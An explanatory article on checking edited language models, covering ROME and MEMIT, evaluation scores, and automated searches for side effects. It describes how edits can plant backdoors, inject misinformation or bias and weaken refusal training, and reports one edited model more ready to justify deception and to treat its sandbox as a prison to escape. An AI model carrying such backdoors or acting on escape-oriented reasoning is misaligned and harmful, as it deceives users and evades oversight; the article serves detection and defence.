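# Checking edited neural networks: how malicious or unintended changes to a model could be detected

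## How a trained model is changed, and what there is to check

Checking edited neural networks is the part of AI security concerned with finding out whether a change to a trained model did what its author says and nothing else. The models are mostly large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies and research groups publish many of them on platforms such as Hugging Face, where users download them, adapt them and upload the results for others. An adapted model may be better at summarising news or writing code, but it may also carry a change that its description leaves out. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* that the platforms do not check for such changes.

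### What the file contains

A model file stores the model's weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. These matrices form a stack of layers that process the text in turn. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. From the last of these vectors, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token it could write next, then converts the logits into probabilities. Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately, using two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them.

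Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data and may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. A model edit has a narrower aim. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) defines it as an efficient update of one specific piece of knowledge that keeps unrelated knowledge intact.

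### How ROME writes a fact

Editing methods mostly treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with an outdated name. The edit that corrects it is (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz → Friedrich Merz).

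The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues built it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test an idea about where models store facts. They ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. They then scrambled the subject's name with noise, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and put back one clean activation at a time to see which of them restored the answer. A single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

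ROME edits a fact by treating one MLP matrix in the middle of the model as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector that enters the matrix when the model has just read the subject's name. The value is the vector that comes out, and later layers draw the fact from it. ROME computes the key by averaging over several short texts that end with the subject. It then searches for a value that makes the model predict the new object, while keeping the model's continuations of a prompt such as "Germany is a" (if the subject is Germany) close to what they were. Only the last step changes any weights, altering the matrix so that the key gives the new value.

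That step is easiest to follow in two dimensions, without a weighting that ROME adds. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The key k = (1, 0) then gives the old value (1, 0). Suppose the wanted value is v = (1, 3). The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The difference between the wanted and current values, v − Wk, is (0, 3), and kᵀk is 1. Multiplying the column (0, 3) by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with a 3 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, so W′ has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). The key (1, 0) now gives (1, 3), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it is orthogonal to k. But the key (1, 1) overlaps with k, so its value changes unintentionally from (1, 1) to (1, 4). In general, the output for a key q shifts by (v − Wk)(kᵀq)/(kᵀk), in proportion to q's overlap with k.

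Keys in a real model overlap, so ROME uses a weighting to limit how much an edit to one key affects the others. It replaces kᵀ in both places with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C records which directions keys commonly take. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text. The weighting makes the edit give more weight to directions that keys seldom take in ordinary text.

A matrix of this kind, one column times one row, is called a rank-one update. The singular value decomposition (SVD) can be used to write any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, so methods for detecting edits often use it.

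A full ROME edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics card. Each edit writes one fact in one direction. After an edit changes how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the model may still place the Space Needle in Seattle, and changing both takes two edits. A successor, MEMIT, writes many facts at once by spreading a single calculated change over several layers.

### Why editing attracts attackers

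Meng and colleagues themselves warned that others could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model. Youssef and colleagues described this risk in more detail, and their comparison of methods shows that an attacker needs little data. An attacker also needs little skill, because free software libraries offer the main methods ready to run.

| Method | Examples needed to change one fact | Original weights changed | Weights added |
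|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | thousands | 100% | none |
| LoRA | hundreds | none | about 1% |
| ROME | 1 | at most 1% | none |
| MEMIT | 1 | at most 3.4% | none |

The entry for LoRA applies only if the correction is stored separately. A publisher can also add the correction to the original matrices, and the result then looks like any other model file.

Researchers have demonstrated four misuses. One is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. If a bank let a model decide on loans, an applicant who knew the trigger could always be approved. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, planted backdoors by editing with 15 sample texts. This took 120 seconds on GPT-2 XL, against more than two hours for fine-tuning on 67,349 examples, and 380 seconds on GPT-J, which has six billion weights. The trigger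 worked in nearly every test, and performance on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1%. When Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the full clean dataset for two classification tasks, the trigger still worked in 85% to 100% of cases. Both models were already small and dated in 2024, so these timings don't show how long the edit would take on today's largest models.

Inserting misinformation is the most direct misuse, since the same methods can write a true or a false fact into a model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used ROME to write false claims into Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. For claims about everyday matters, such as what vaccines contain, the share of questions the model answered falsely as intended rose from 1% to 90%. For obscure technical claims, it rose from 2% to 52%.

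The same team injected bias by writing single stereotyped sentences into the model, then gave it a standard test in which the unbiased answer is "unknown". Here the effect spread, and a sentence about gender raised the share of biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender.

Editing can also weaken safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to write one harmful answer into Llama-2-7b-chat, then had GPT-4 grade the model's replies to other questions. On the topic of fake news and propaganda, the share of unethical replies rose from 30.1% to 66.0%. The damage was mostly limited to the edited topic, with the share on other topics rising from 30.4% to 34.5%. In four of the sixteen topics tested, the edit produced no rise even on its own topic.

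Edits like these do little damage to scores on general benchmarks, but more specific questions may well reveal some. Chen and colleagues gave the edited Llama four general tests of knowledge and reasoning and found almost no change. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.1% after a misinformation edit, and to 59.9% after well-meant edits that corrected errors. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, made five edits in a row and got much the same result. They also tested whether unrelated knowledge had survived, and after ROME edits the three models they tried kept their old answers to only 41% to 50% of those questions.

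### How serious the threat is

Editing may ruin a model, leaving an attacker with something nobody would use, and there is good evidence that this happens after many edits. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence with five pairings of model and method. Three of the five fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the score for edit success stayed perfect. In *ManiEdit* (2026), models edited with two older methods dropped to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits.

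Newer methods do better. On those tasks, the method that *ManiEdit* proposes stayed within 1–2% of the unedited model after 500 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores comparable to the unedited model's on most general tasks after 10,000 edits, where other methods had declined sharply after 5,000. Such high edit counts matter to someone who wants to keep a model's facts current for years, but they hardly matter for misuse, because an attacker who wants one false answer needs only one edit. Chen and colleagues found little damage after a single edit. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that some single ROME edits made models collapse, but later versions of the code avoided this.

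Most people use closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot edit, and this limits how many people a tampered open model would reach directly. But it does little to protect the people who depend on open models. Youssef and colleagues argue that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that what they write with them reaches readers who never chose a model. An employee with access to the weights could also edit a closed model.

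The last objection is that the risks are not new, since unedited models already produce falsehoods and biased answers. Youssef and colleagues agree that the harms are old but argue that editing makes them harder to check for. Many tests for bias and misinformation look for patterns across a large number of answers, and a model with one altered fact may not show any. This seems right for misinformation and backdoors, but the evidence on bias partly contradicts it. When Chen and colleagues edited single stereotyped sentences into models, the models became more biased in general, so an ordinary bias test could have detected the edits.

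### Four questions about a changed model

Someone who receives a changed model can ask whether the edit did what its author claimed, whether it did anything else, whether the file is the one the publisher released, and whether the model came from the declared procedure.

An edit can do less than its author claims, even when the author is honest. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that had been edited to give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The models gave "English" as intended, but they also completed the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods failed on negated prompts like this one, on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit links the name to the new word and takes little account of the words between them. The usual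 tests of edit success include no negated prompts, so they missed this failure.

Checking whether the change did anything else is harder, because the possible side effects can't all be listed. After 1,000 edits, one of Anand's models had exactly the same MMLU score as before. But its accuracy when answering from retrieved documents that contradicted each other had fallen from 59.2% to 47.1%, even though the questions were about facts that no edit had touched.

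A separate check is whether the file is the publisher's original, since an attacker can upload a tampered model under a similar name. A match with the original proves only that the file is the publisher's, so this check cannot detect a backdoor that the publisher planted.

When a change to a model is large and appears legitimate, users need to check how it was made. Youssef and colleagues imagine a publisher offering a model as a better news summariser, fine-tuned on a large news collection. The claim may be true, but the publisher may also have added a few edits that favour a political view, and good summaries do not rule this out. The user would need to know that the model results solely from the stated training on the stated data, and Youssef and colleagues call for ways to verify this. Even then, the model could have learned something harmful from the stated data.

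### What the checker holds

How fully a checker can answer any of these questions depends on which of five levels of access they have.

- With text outputs alone, as for a model behind a web service, the checker can put questions and read the answers. This is enough for benchmarks and for tests of the claimed edit. It reveals a backdoor only if the checker happens on the trigger.

- Logits add how close the model came to answering otherwise, so a shift can show before it changes any word of the text. Mao and colleagues could detect facts that an attacker had slipped into the prompt, with the weights untouched, from output probabilities alone.

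- With the weights, the checker can run the model at will, read its activations and examine the matrices. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier on outputs and activations that recognised ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but it needed training for each editing method and did not carry over well to others. The tracing work of Youssef and colleagues starts from the edited weights alone, without the original matrix or any hint of the fact. They expected a ROME edit to stand out among the largest pieces of the edited matrix's SVD. The toy case shows why: the two pieces of W both have size 1, and those of W′ have sizes of about 3.3 and 0.3.

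- With the weights and the base model, the trusted original, the checker can subtract one from the other. In the toy case W′ − W is the matrix with a single 3 in it, which gives away both the key and what the edit added to its value. After full fine-tuning the difference may spread over every matrix in the model, and the subtraction shows that much has changed without showing what it means.

- A training record contains the data, the code, the settings and perhaps saved versions of the model from along the way. With it a checker can try to repeat the training, or part of it, and compare the result with the published file. But the publisher wrote the record, and a dishonest one can leave the extra edit out of it, so the checker also needs some way to tie the record to the weights.

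## Testing whether an edit did what it claimed

The most direct way to check an edit is to question the edited model. Nearly every paper on editing does this, and most report the same three scores. These scores are easy to compute, but for several years they made edits look much better than they were.

### The three standard scores

Meng and colleagues defined the scores for ROME by comparing two probabilities. Write P(new) for the probability that the edited model gives to the new object after a prompt, and P(old) for the probability it gives to the old one. Then:

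- efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which P(new) > P(old);
- generalisation is the share of paraphrased prompts for which P(new) > P(old);
- specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which P(old) > P(new).

A neighbouring subject shares the object that the edited subject had before the edit. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, Seattle's other landmarks are its neighbours, and the model should still place them in Seattle. Meng and colleagues' test set, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false facts to write into a model, each with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbours.

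Other papers call the scores reliability, generality and locality. Locality usually covers more than specificity. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines it as requiring the edited model to answer any unrelated question as the original did. If f is the original model and f′ the edited one, locality is the share of unrelated prompts x for which f′(x) = f(x).

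In this example, with figures invented for illustration, an edit is meant to change a model's answer for the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. After "The chancellor of Germany is", the edited model gives Merz a probability of 62% and Scholz 9%. This is the edit's only prompt and it succeeds, so efficacy is 100%. The checker then tries 20 paraphrases, such as "The head of the German government is". Merz is more probable than Scholz in 17 of them, so generalisation is 85%. No other country has had Scholz as chancellor, so the edit has no neighbours in the strict sense, and the checker measures locality instead, using 50 unrelated questions. The original and edited models give the same answer to 41 of them, so locality is 82%. In one of the nine changed answers, the edited model names Merz as chancellor of Austria.

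Meng and colleagues combine the scores with a harmonic mean, here 3 / (1/1.00 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.82) = 0.88. A harmonic mean falls steeply when any one score is low. If only 5 of the 50 unrelated answers had survived, the ordinary average would still be 65%, but the harmonic mean would be 25%. Meng and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-J on single facts. Efficacy was 100% and generalisation 96.6%, but specificity was only 10.3%, so the combined score was 25.5%, compared with 91.5% for ROME.

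Unrelated questions chosen at random can miss the damage an edit does, because that damage is most likely on closely related subjects, which random questions rarely cover. An older test set, zsRE, draws its unrelated questions at random from a large pool of facts. On zsRE, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% for specificity before any editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods. On CounterFact, two of those methods cut specificity from 78.1% to about 40%.

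### What happens when the model answers freely

Comparing the probabilities of the new and old answers is a lenient test. A model that gives Merz 2%, Scholz 1% and some third person 60% passes, although it would name the third person if asked. Many papers use a stricter test that compares the model's tokens with the right answer, but they usually make it easier by using teacher forcing. At each step, the test gives the model the correct answer so far and checks only the next token. If the model would have begun with "Angela", the test supplies "Friedrich" anyway and gives credit if the model then predicts "Merz".

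In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They picked out those that a model got wrong, made one edit at a time to correct each, and then had the edited model answer unaided, as it would for a user. With Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

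The new questions were somewhat harder, but that explains little of the fall. When Yang and colleagues tested on CounterFact under the same realistic conditions, average success over several models dropped from 96.5% to 55.7%. They then changed the test conditions one at a time, using 3,000 of their questions and Llama 3 8B. The table shows the results for four methods under these changes. The last, WISE, stores new facts in a separate memory added to the model.

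| Test conditions (each row adds one change) | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the answer, with no credit for matching tokens | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
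| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The largest drop for ROME is in the last row. The older test cut each answer to the length of the correct one, which hid any text after that point. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the test kept only the correct "April 1st". Another gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name. A checker might accept the second answer as evidence that the edit added the fact, but few people would want to use a model that repeats itself this way.

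Scores also varied widely around the 38.5% average. The best method, a constrained form of fine-tuning, scored 61.1%, ROME scored 58.5%, and a method called GRACE scored 1.2%. ROME therefore did better than the average suggests, but its score was still far below the 95.5% it got on the same questions under the older test.

Even a correct free-form answer may rest on little more than a link between two words. Liu and colleagues found that their edited models also gave the new answer to negated prompts. In a second check, they asked the model to judge whether the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact edits but judged only 37.3% of the same statements true, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

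The results on negation varied more across datasets than the paper's summary suggests. After editing with each of the nine methods, Llama 3 gave the new answer to negated prompts in 83% to 89% of cases on zsRE, but only 4% to 8% on Wiki-Counterfact. An unedited model may also handle negation badly, so a checker should test the original model on the same negated prompts.

### Facts that should change as a consequence

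An edit that updates Germany's chancellor should also change the answers to related questions, such as those about the chancellor's spouse and party (now the CDU rather than the SPD). None of the three standard scores tests this, so a model can pass all of them and still give Scholz's party as the current chancellor's.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test set called RippleEdits for such consequences. One of their examples is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new, invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. It leads to six kinds of question:

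- whether Nicholas now has Prince as a sibling (logical generalisation);
- what the siblings of Prince do for a living, which now includes Nicholas's profession;
- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are, since the founder is Prince;
- whether the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson", another name for the same man;
- whether Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still a sibling;
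- whether Prince still has the same mother.

Cohen and colleagues kept only the edits that had worked on the main question, and only the follow-up questions whose facts the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy on those follow-up questions was still only 38% to 66%, depending on the model. Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting for questions that used alternative names, but much lower for logical generalisation, which *ChainEdit* (2025) also identifies as the most challenging kind. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for famous ones, which have more connected facts to update.

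Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures after ROME edits for each of three models and found the outdated answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the edit had disturbed related knowledge without updating it, and the model gave another wrong answer, produced unrelated text or wrote something like "unknown".

Cohen and colleagues tested whether these models were too weak to work out the consequences of a new fact. They left the weights alone and put the fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". LLaMA 7B then scored 29 points higher on average than it did after a ROME edit. So the model could reason from the new fact when it was in the prompt, and much of the failure came from the edit.

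An edited model can recall a new fact but fail questions that combine it with other facts. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions that require two to four facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister, after editing one or more facts in each chain. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before editing. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions correctly. Letting the model reason step by step raised this to 19.9%. Even these scores are generous, because each question had three wordings and a correct answer to any one of them counted.

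More recent models do better on this kind of question. Mao and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with ROME and measured 99.1% edit success and 58.4% portability, which is the score on questions that require using the new fact. These questions differ from those in MQuAKE, so the results are not directly comparable, but the model still scored more than 40 points lower on using the fact than on recalling it.

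### Damage to the rest of the model

An edit can also harm abilities unrelated to the edited fact. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports general benchmark scores taken during long sequences of edits. Llama 2 7B scored 45.9% on the MMLU exam before editing. With ROME, it scored 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model no longer produced usable answers. Given a school arithmetic problem, it wrote "4." repeatedly.

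One study concluded that most editing methods were suitable for a few dozen edits at most, though its results varied widely. PMET, a relative of MEMIT, left Llama 2 nearly unharmed after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral 7B's scores to zero after 20. A checker therefore can't rely on a method's good record with another model.

In the same experiments, a single ROME edit changed the MMLU score by less than 0.1 points. Other researchers reported in 2024 that single ROME edits made models collapse, but this happened because the original ROME code used keys inconsistently. Yang and colleagues note this problem and used a corrected version of the code to avoid it. The ROME formula divides by the product of a key with itself. If the code uses two different versions of the key and they are nearly perpendicular, the product is close to zero and the change to the weights becomes enormous. Such a collapse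 is at least easy to notice, since the model fails at almost everything.

Damage from long sequences of edits proved harder to fix. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits made one at a time, average success under realistic conditions was about 10%, and ROME's was 0.1%. New edits also disturbed earlier ones. When they made 100 MEMIT edits in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the later ones.

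### What newer methods improved

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced the best-known remedy, which restricts the directions in which an edit can change a matrix. In the two-dimensional example from the description of ROME, the edit gave the key (1, 0) the new value (1, 3) but also changed the value for (1, 1), which should have stayed the same. To protect (1, 1), AlphaEdit allows only changes that act along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1). Leaving aside a smoothing term, the edited matrix then has the rows (1, 0) and (3, −2). It maps (1, 0) to (1, 3), as intended, and still maps (1, 1) to (1, 1).

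The protected edit changes the output for the key (0, 1), which the plain edit did not affect, to (0, −2). Protecting that key as well would leave no direction in which to make the edit. A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, and AlphaEdit uses the SVD to find directions along which a large sample of keys has almost no component. Its guarantee applies only to the sampled keys, so outputs for other keys can still change.

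Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main scores. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, efficacy was 99.3% and generalisation 93.4%, but specificity had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%, so the guarantee had not protected many of the neighbours. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models tested, which is no better than chance because the score only compares two probabilities. GPT-J rose back to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, though Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it had really recovered. By then Llama 3's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1. HiEdit, the newer method that held up on most general tasks after 10,000 edits, may have raised this limit.

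Efficacy also depended on the model. AlphaEdit reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5 but stayed below 50% on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in design are the reason. Phi-3 merges matrices that most models keep separate, and Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP, which upsets the calculation behind the edit.

Suresh and Hariharan's most worrying observation was that the edited models wrote incoherently even though their scores on the three standard measures (efficacy, generalisation and specificity) matched the published values. Part of the cause was a fault in the code that generated the text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or some remaining fault in the code caused this.

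Others report that newer edits do little general damage. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a version of MEMIT to two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Average scores on six general tasks stayed within 0.5 points of the unedited model for one and 1.8 points for the other. The later work shows progress in preserving general ability over many edits, but less sign of progress in making a model treat the new fact as true. When Liu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5 with AlphaEdit, it gave the new answer for 86.0% of CounterFact edits but judged 31.2% of them true.

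### A minimum acceptance test

These results suggest what a tester should require before accepting an edit. The tester needs the original model as well as the edited one, and should fix the questions and pass marks before reading any answers. For the German chancellor, a minimum test would contain the following:

- Twenty or more wordings of the question, some of them inside longer instructions. The model writes until it stops, and the tester marks the whole answer. Negated and true-or-false versions belong here too.

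- Questions about consequences, such as the chancellor's party, together with the simple questions they depend on. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. If the combined question fails, the tester can then see whether one of the two facts is missing or the model fails to connect them.

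- Questions close to the edit whose answers should stay the same, about other heads of government, other facts about Germany, and Scholz, who was still born in Osnabrück.

- General benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests, run on both models, and a sample of longer texts for a person to read.

- If the file contains several edits, a repeat of all these tests after the last one.

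Few edits made with current methods would pass all the questions on consequences, so the tester has to decide how many failures to accept. Getting the chancellor's party wrong may be tolerable in a recipe chatbot but not in a tool for journalists.

Suppose a tester asks an edited model 1,000 questions unrelated to the edit, and every answer is the same as before. The tester can then be fairly confident that the edit changed the answers to fewer than 3 in 1,000 questions of that kind. If it had changed a share p of them, the chance of seeing no change would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% once p exceeds 0.3%. This limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the 1,000, not to topics or wordings that the tester left out.

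Those omissions are hard to avoid. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that RippleEdits doesn't test whether editing the capital of France leaves the model's answer about Poland's population unchanged. There are too many distant facts to test, and no automatic way to decide which of them an edit should affect.

A backdoor makes the problem worse, because its author chooses which inputs trigger the hidden behaviour. If the trigger is a particular pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a thousand ordinary questions contain only a tiny fraction of them. As Youssef and colleagues point out, a malicious editor also wants high efficacy, generalisation and specificity, since a model with all three gives the planted answer where intended and behaves normally everywhere else.

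## Searching for side effects that nobody listed

A list of test questions can reveal only the side effects that its author thought of. To look for others, a checker can give the original and the edited model the same large set of prompts and have a third language model describe how their answers differ. The checker needs only the text outputs of both models. Two sets of answers always differ somewhere, if only by chance, so the checker also has to test each description before believing it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a procedure that generates and tests these descriptions.

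### How the comparison works

1. Sort the prompts into groups with similar meaning. Pope and colleagues drew on three existing sets. The persona set has 135 groups of statements about character and opinions, and asks the model whether it would say them. TruthfulQA (15 groups) asks questions that invite common misconceptions. BOLD (50 groups) gives the first words of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish.

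2. Let both models answer freely, with the same settings, in up to 112 tokens.

3. For each group, show GPT-5 20 answers from each model and ask it to describe the difference in about 100 words at most. This description is the hypothesis.

4. Give the hypothesis to a second, cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, with one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Qwen scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model, without knowing which model wrote it. For edited models, this step produced 200 scores per hypothesis, half of them for each model's answers.

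5. Keep the hypotheses whose scores separate the two models better than chance would.

6. Have GPT-5 sort the surviving hypotheses into themes for a person to read.

The fifth step uses AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model scored higher than one from the edited model, with a tie counting as half. If three answers from the original scored 80, 60 and 40, and three from the edited model scored 70, 30 and 20, the original's answer is higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A useless description gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

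Even a useless description will sometimes score above 0.5 by luck. The p-value from the Mann–Whitney test is the probability that a useless description would get an AUC at least as high as the one observed. With N scores, the AUC of a useless description typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/√(3N), which is 0.04 for 200 scores. It would then reach 0.57 or more about once in twenty tries.

With a 5% threshold for each test, about seven of the 135 hypotheses would pass even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore limited the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flukes among the accepted hypotheses, to 5%. The method ranks the hypotheses by p-value, smallest first, and finds the last one whose p-value is at most 5% × (its rank)/135. It accepts that hypothesis and all those ranked before it. For 41 hypotheses to pass, the 41st needs a p-value of at most 1.5%,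 which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59. About two of the 41 may still be flukes.

A hypothesis that passes the test helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one description, and a single strong difference can be enough for the whole description to pass.

### Traits planted on purpose

To test whether the procedure finds a known change, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as a person with a particular trait and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each of 36 traits, leaving out the prompts about the planted trait. In every run, the procedure produced a hypothesis naming the trait from at least one of the other 35 groups of prompts, and on average it did so from 65% of them. For example, the model with a Hindu persona cited the Vedas in replies about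 same-sex attraction.

The rate varied a lot between traits. It was 88% for a wish to influence the world but 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing that view. The test was fairly easy, since an instruction to play a character can affect almost any answer, while an edit may affect very few.

### Ten edits to Llama 3

The harder test used ten ROME edits, made one after another to Llama 3 8B. The new facts were obscure, such as that Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, died in Tirana. The edits did well on the usual measures, raising average accuracy on the edited prompts and their paraphrases from 35.8% to 98.3%. The persona set also has a standard yes-or-no version, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". On that benchmark, the edited model's results changed by only about 1.5 percentage points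 on average.

The free answers differed far more. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs, for the edited model and for two other changes that Pope and colleagues examined.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
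| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |

The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, whatever the prompt was about. Given the start of a sentence about an entertainer, it might describe the person as an exile, a political prisoner or the winner of a human-rights award. The hypothesis describing this had an AUC of 0.877. The drift plausibly came from the ten edits, since one involves Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another places a death in Tajikistan, though none mentions Belarus. The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales and answer keys. Pope and colleagues suspect that this came from the question format of the edit prompts.

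The edited model also reportedly endorsed dominance more often and was readier to justify harm or deception. This would matter most to a safety checker, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In the run it summarised, GPT-5 cited 30 hypotheses for the geopolitical drift and eight for the readiness to justify harm or deception. One related hypothesis was that the edited model was more likely to treat a sandbox (a closed test environment) as a prison to escape from. Its AUC was 0.584 on prompts about that subject and 0.492, no better than guessing, on the other groups. The themes themselves are not statistically tested. A checker should treat the ethical drift as a reason for targeted tests, and the drift towards Albania as close to established for this model.

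The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on which model scores them. For the edited model, an average of 29 passed per prompt set with Qwen, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All three scoring models put the changes in the same order, with the reasoning training largest and the unlearning smallest. Pope and colleagues tried only one set of ten edits, so their results don't show how often ROME causes this kind of drift.

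### A change that left almost no trace

The Harry Potter model is a version of Llama 2 7B that was fine-tuned to forget the books and leave everything else alone. On the persona prompts, GPT-5 proposed a difference for every group. By contrast with the edited model, none of the 135 hypotheses passed the test, even though Pope and colleagues collected 400 scores for each, twice as many as for the edited model. This suggests that the test does not readily produce false alarms.

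On BOLD, ten hypotheses passed, with an average AUC of 0.59. The changed model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong profession. None of the hypotheses was about Harry Potter, so the procedure found a mild side effect but missed the change itself, because the prompts weren't about the books. It could also miss a false fact about one politician if no prompt concerned that politician and the edit affected unrelated outputs less than the ten ROME edits did.

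The search cost about $0.09 per hypothesis on average, and $0.10 for the edited model, or roughly $20 for a run of 200 hypotheses. These figures cover the fees for GPT-5 and Qwen but not the computing needed to generate 16,000 to 82,000 answers for each prompt set.

### The assumption that ordinary prompts did not evoke

Model diffing means finding out what changed between two models. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this from text alone. Both used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

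In the first method, a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, then similar differences are grouped and each group is turned into a hypothesis. The second method passes all the answers through a separate reader model. Another network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the reader's activations into features that people can often name, and the method finds which features occur more often in one model's answers. For both methods, a language model then judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

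Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on frequency and accuracy. Frequency, f, is the share of prompts where the described behaviour appears in either answer. Accuracy, a, is the share of those prompts where the hypothesis correctly identifies the model. Earlier work had merged the two into a single score, f(2a − 1), which can hide a rare but serious difference. A behaviour that appears in 10% of prompts and always identifies the model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every prompt but identifies the model only 55% of the time.

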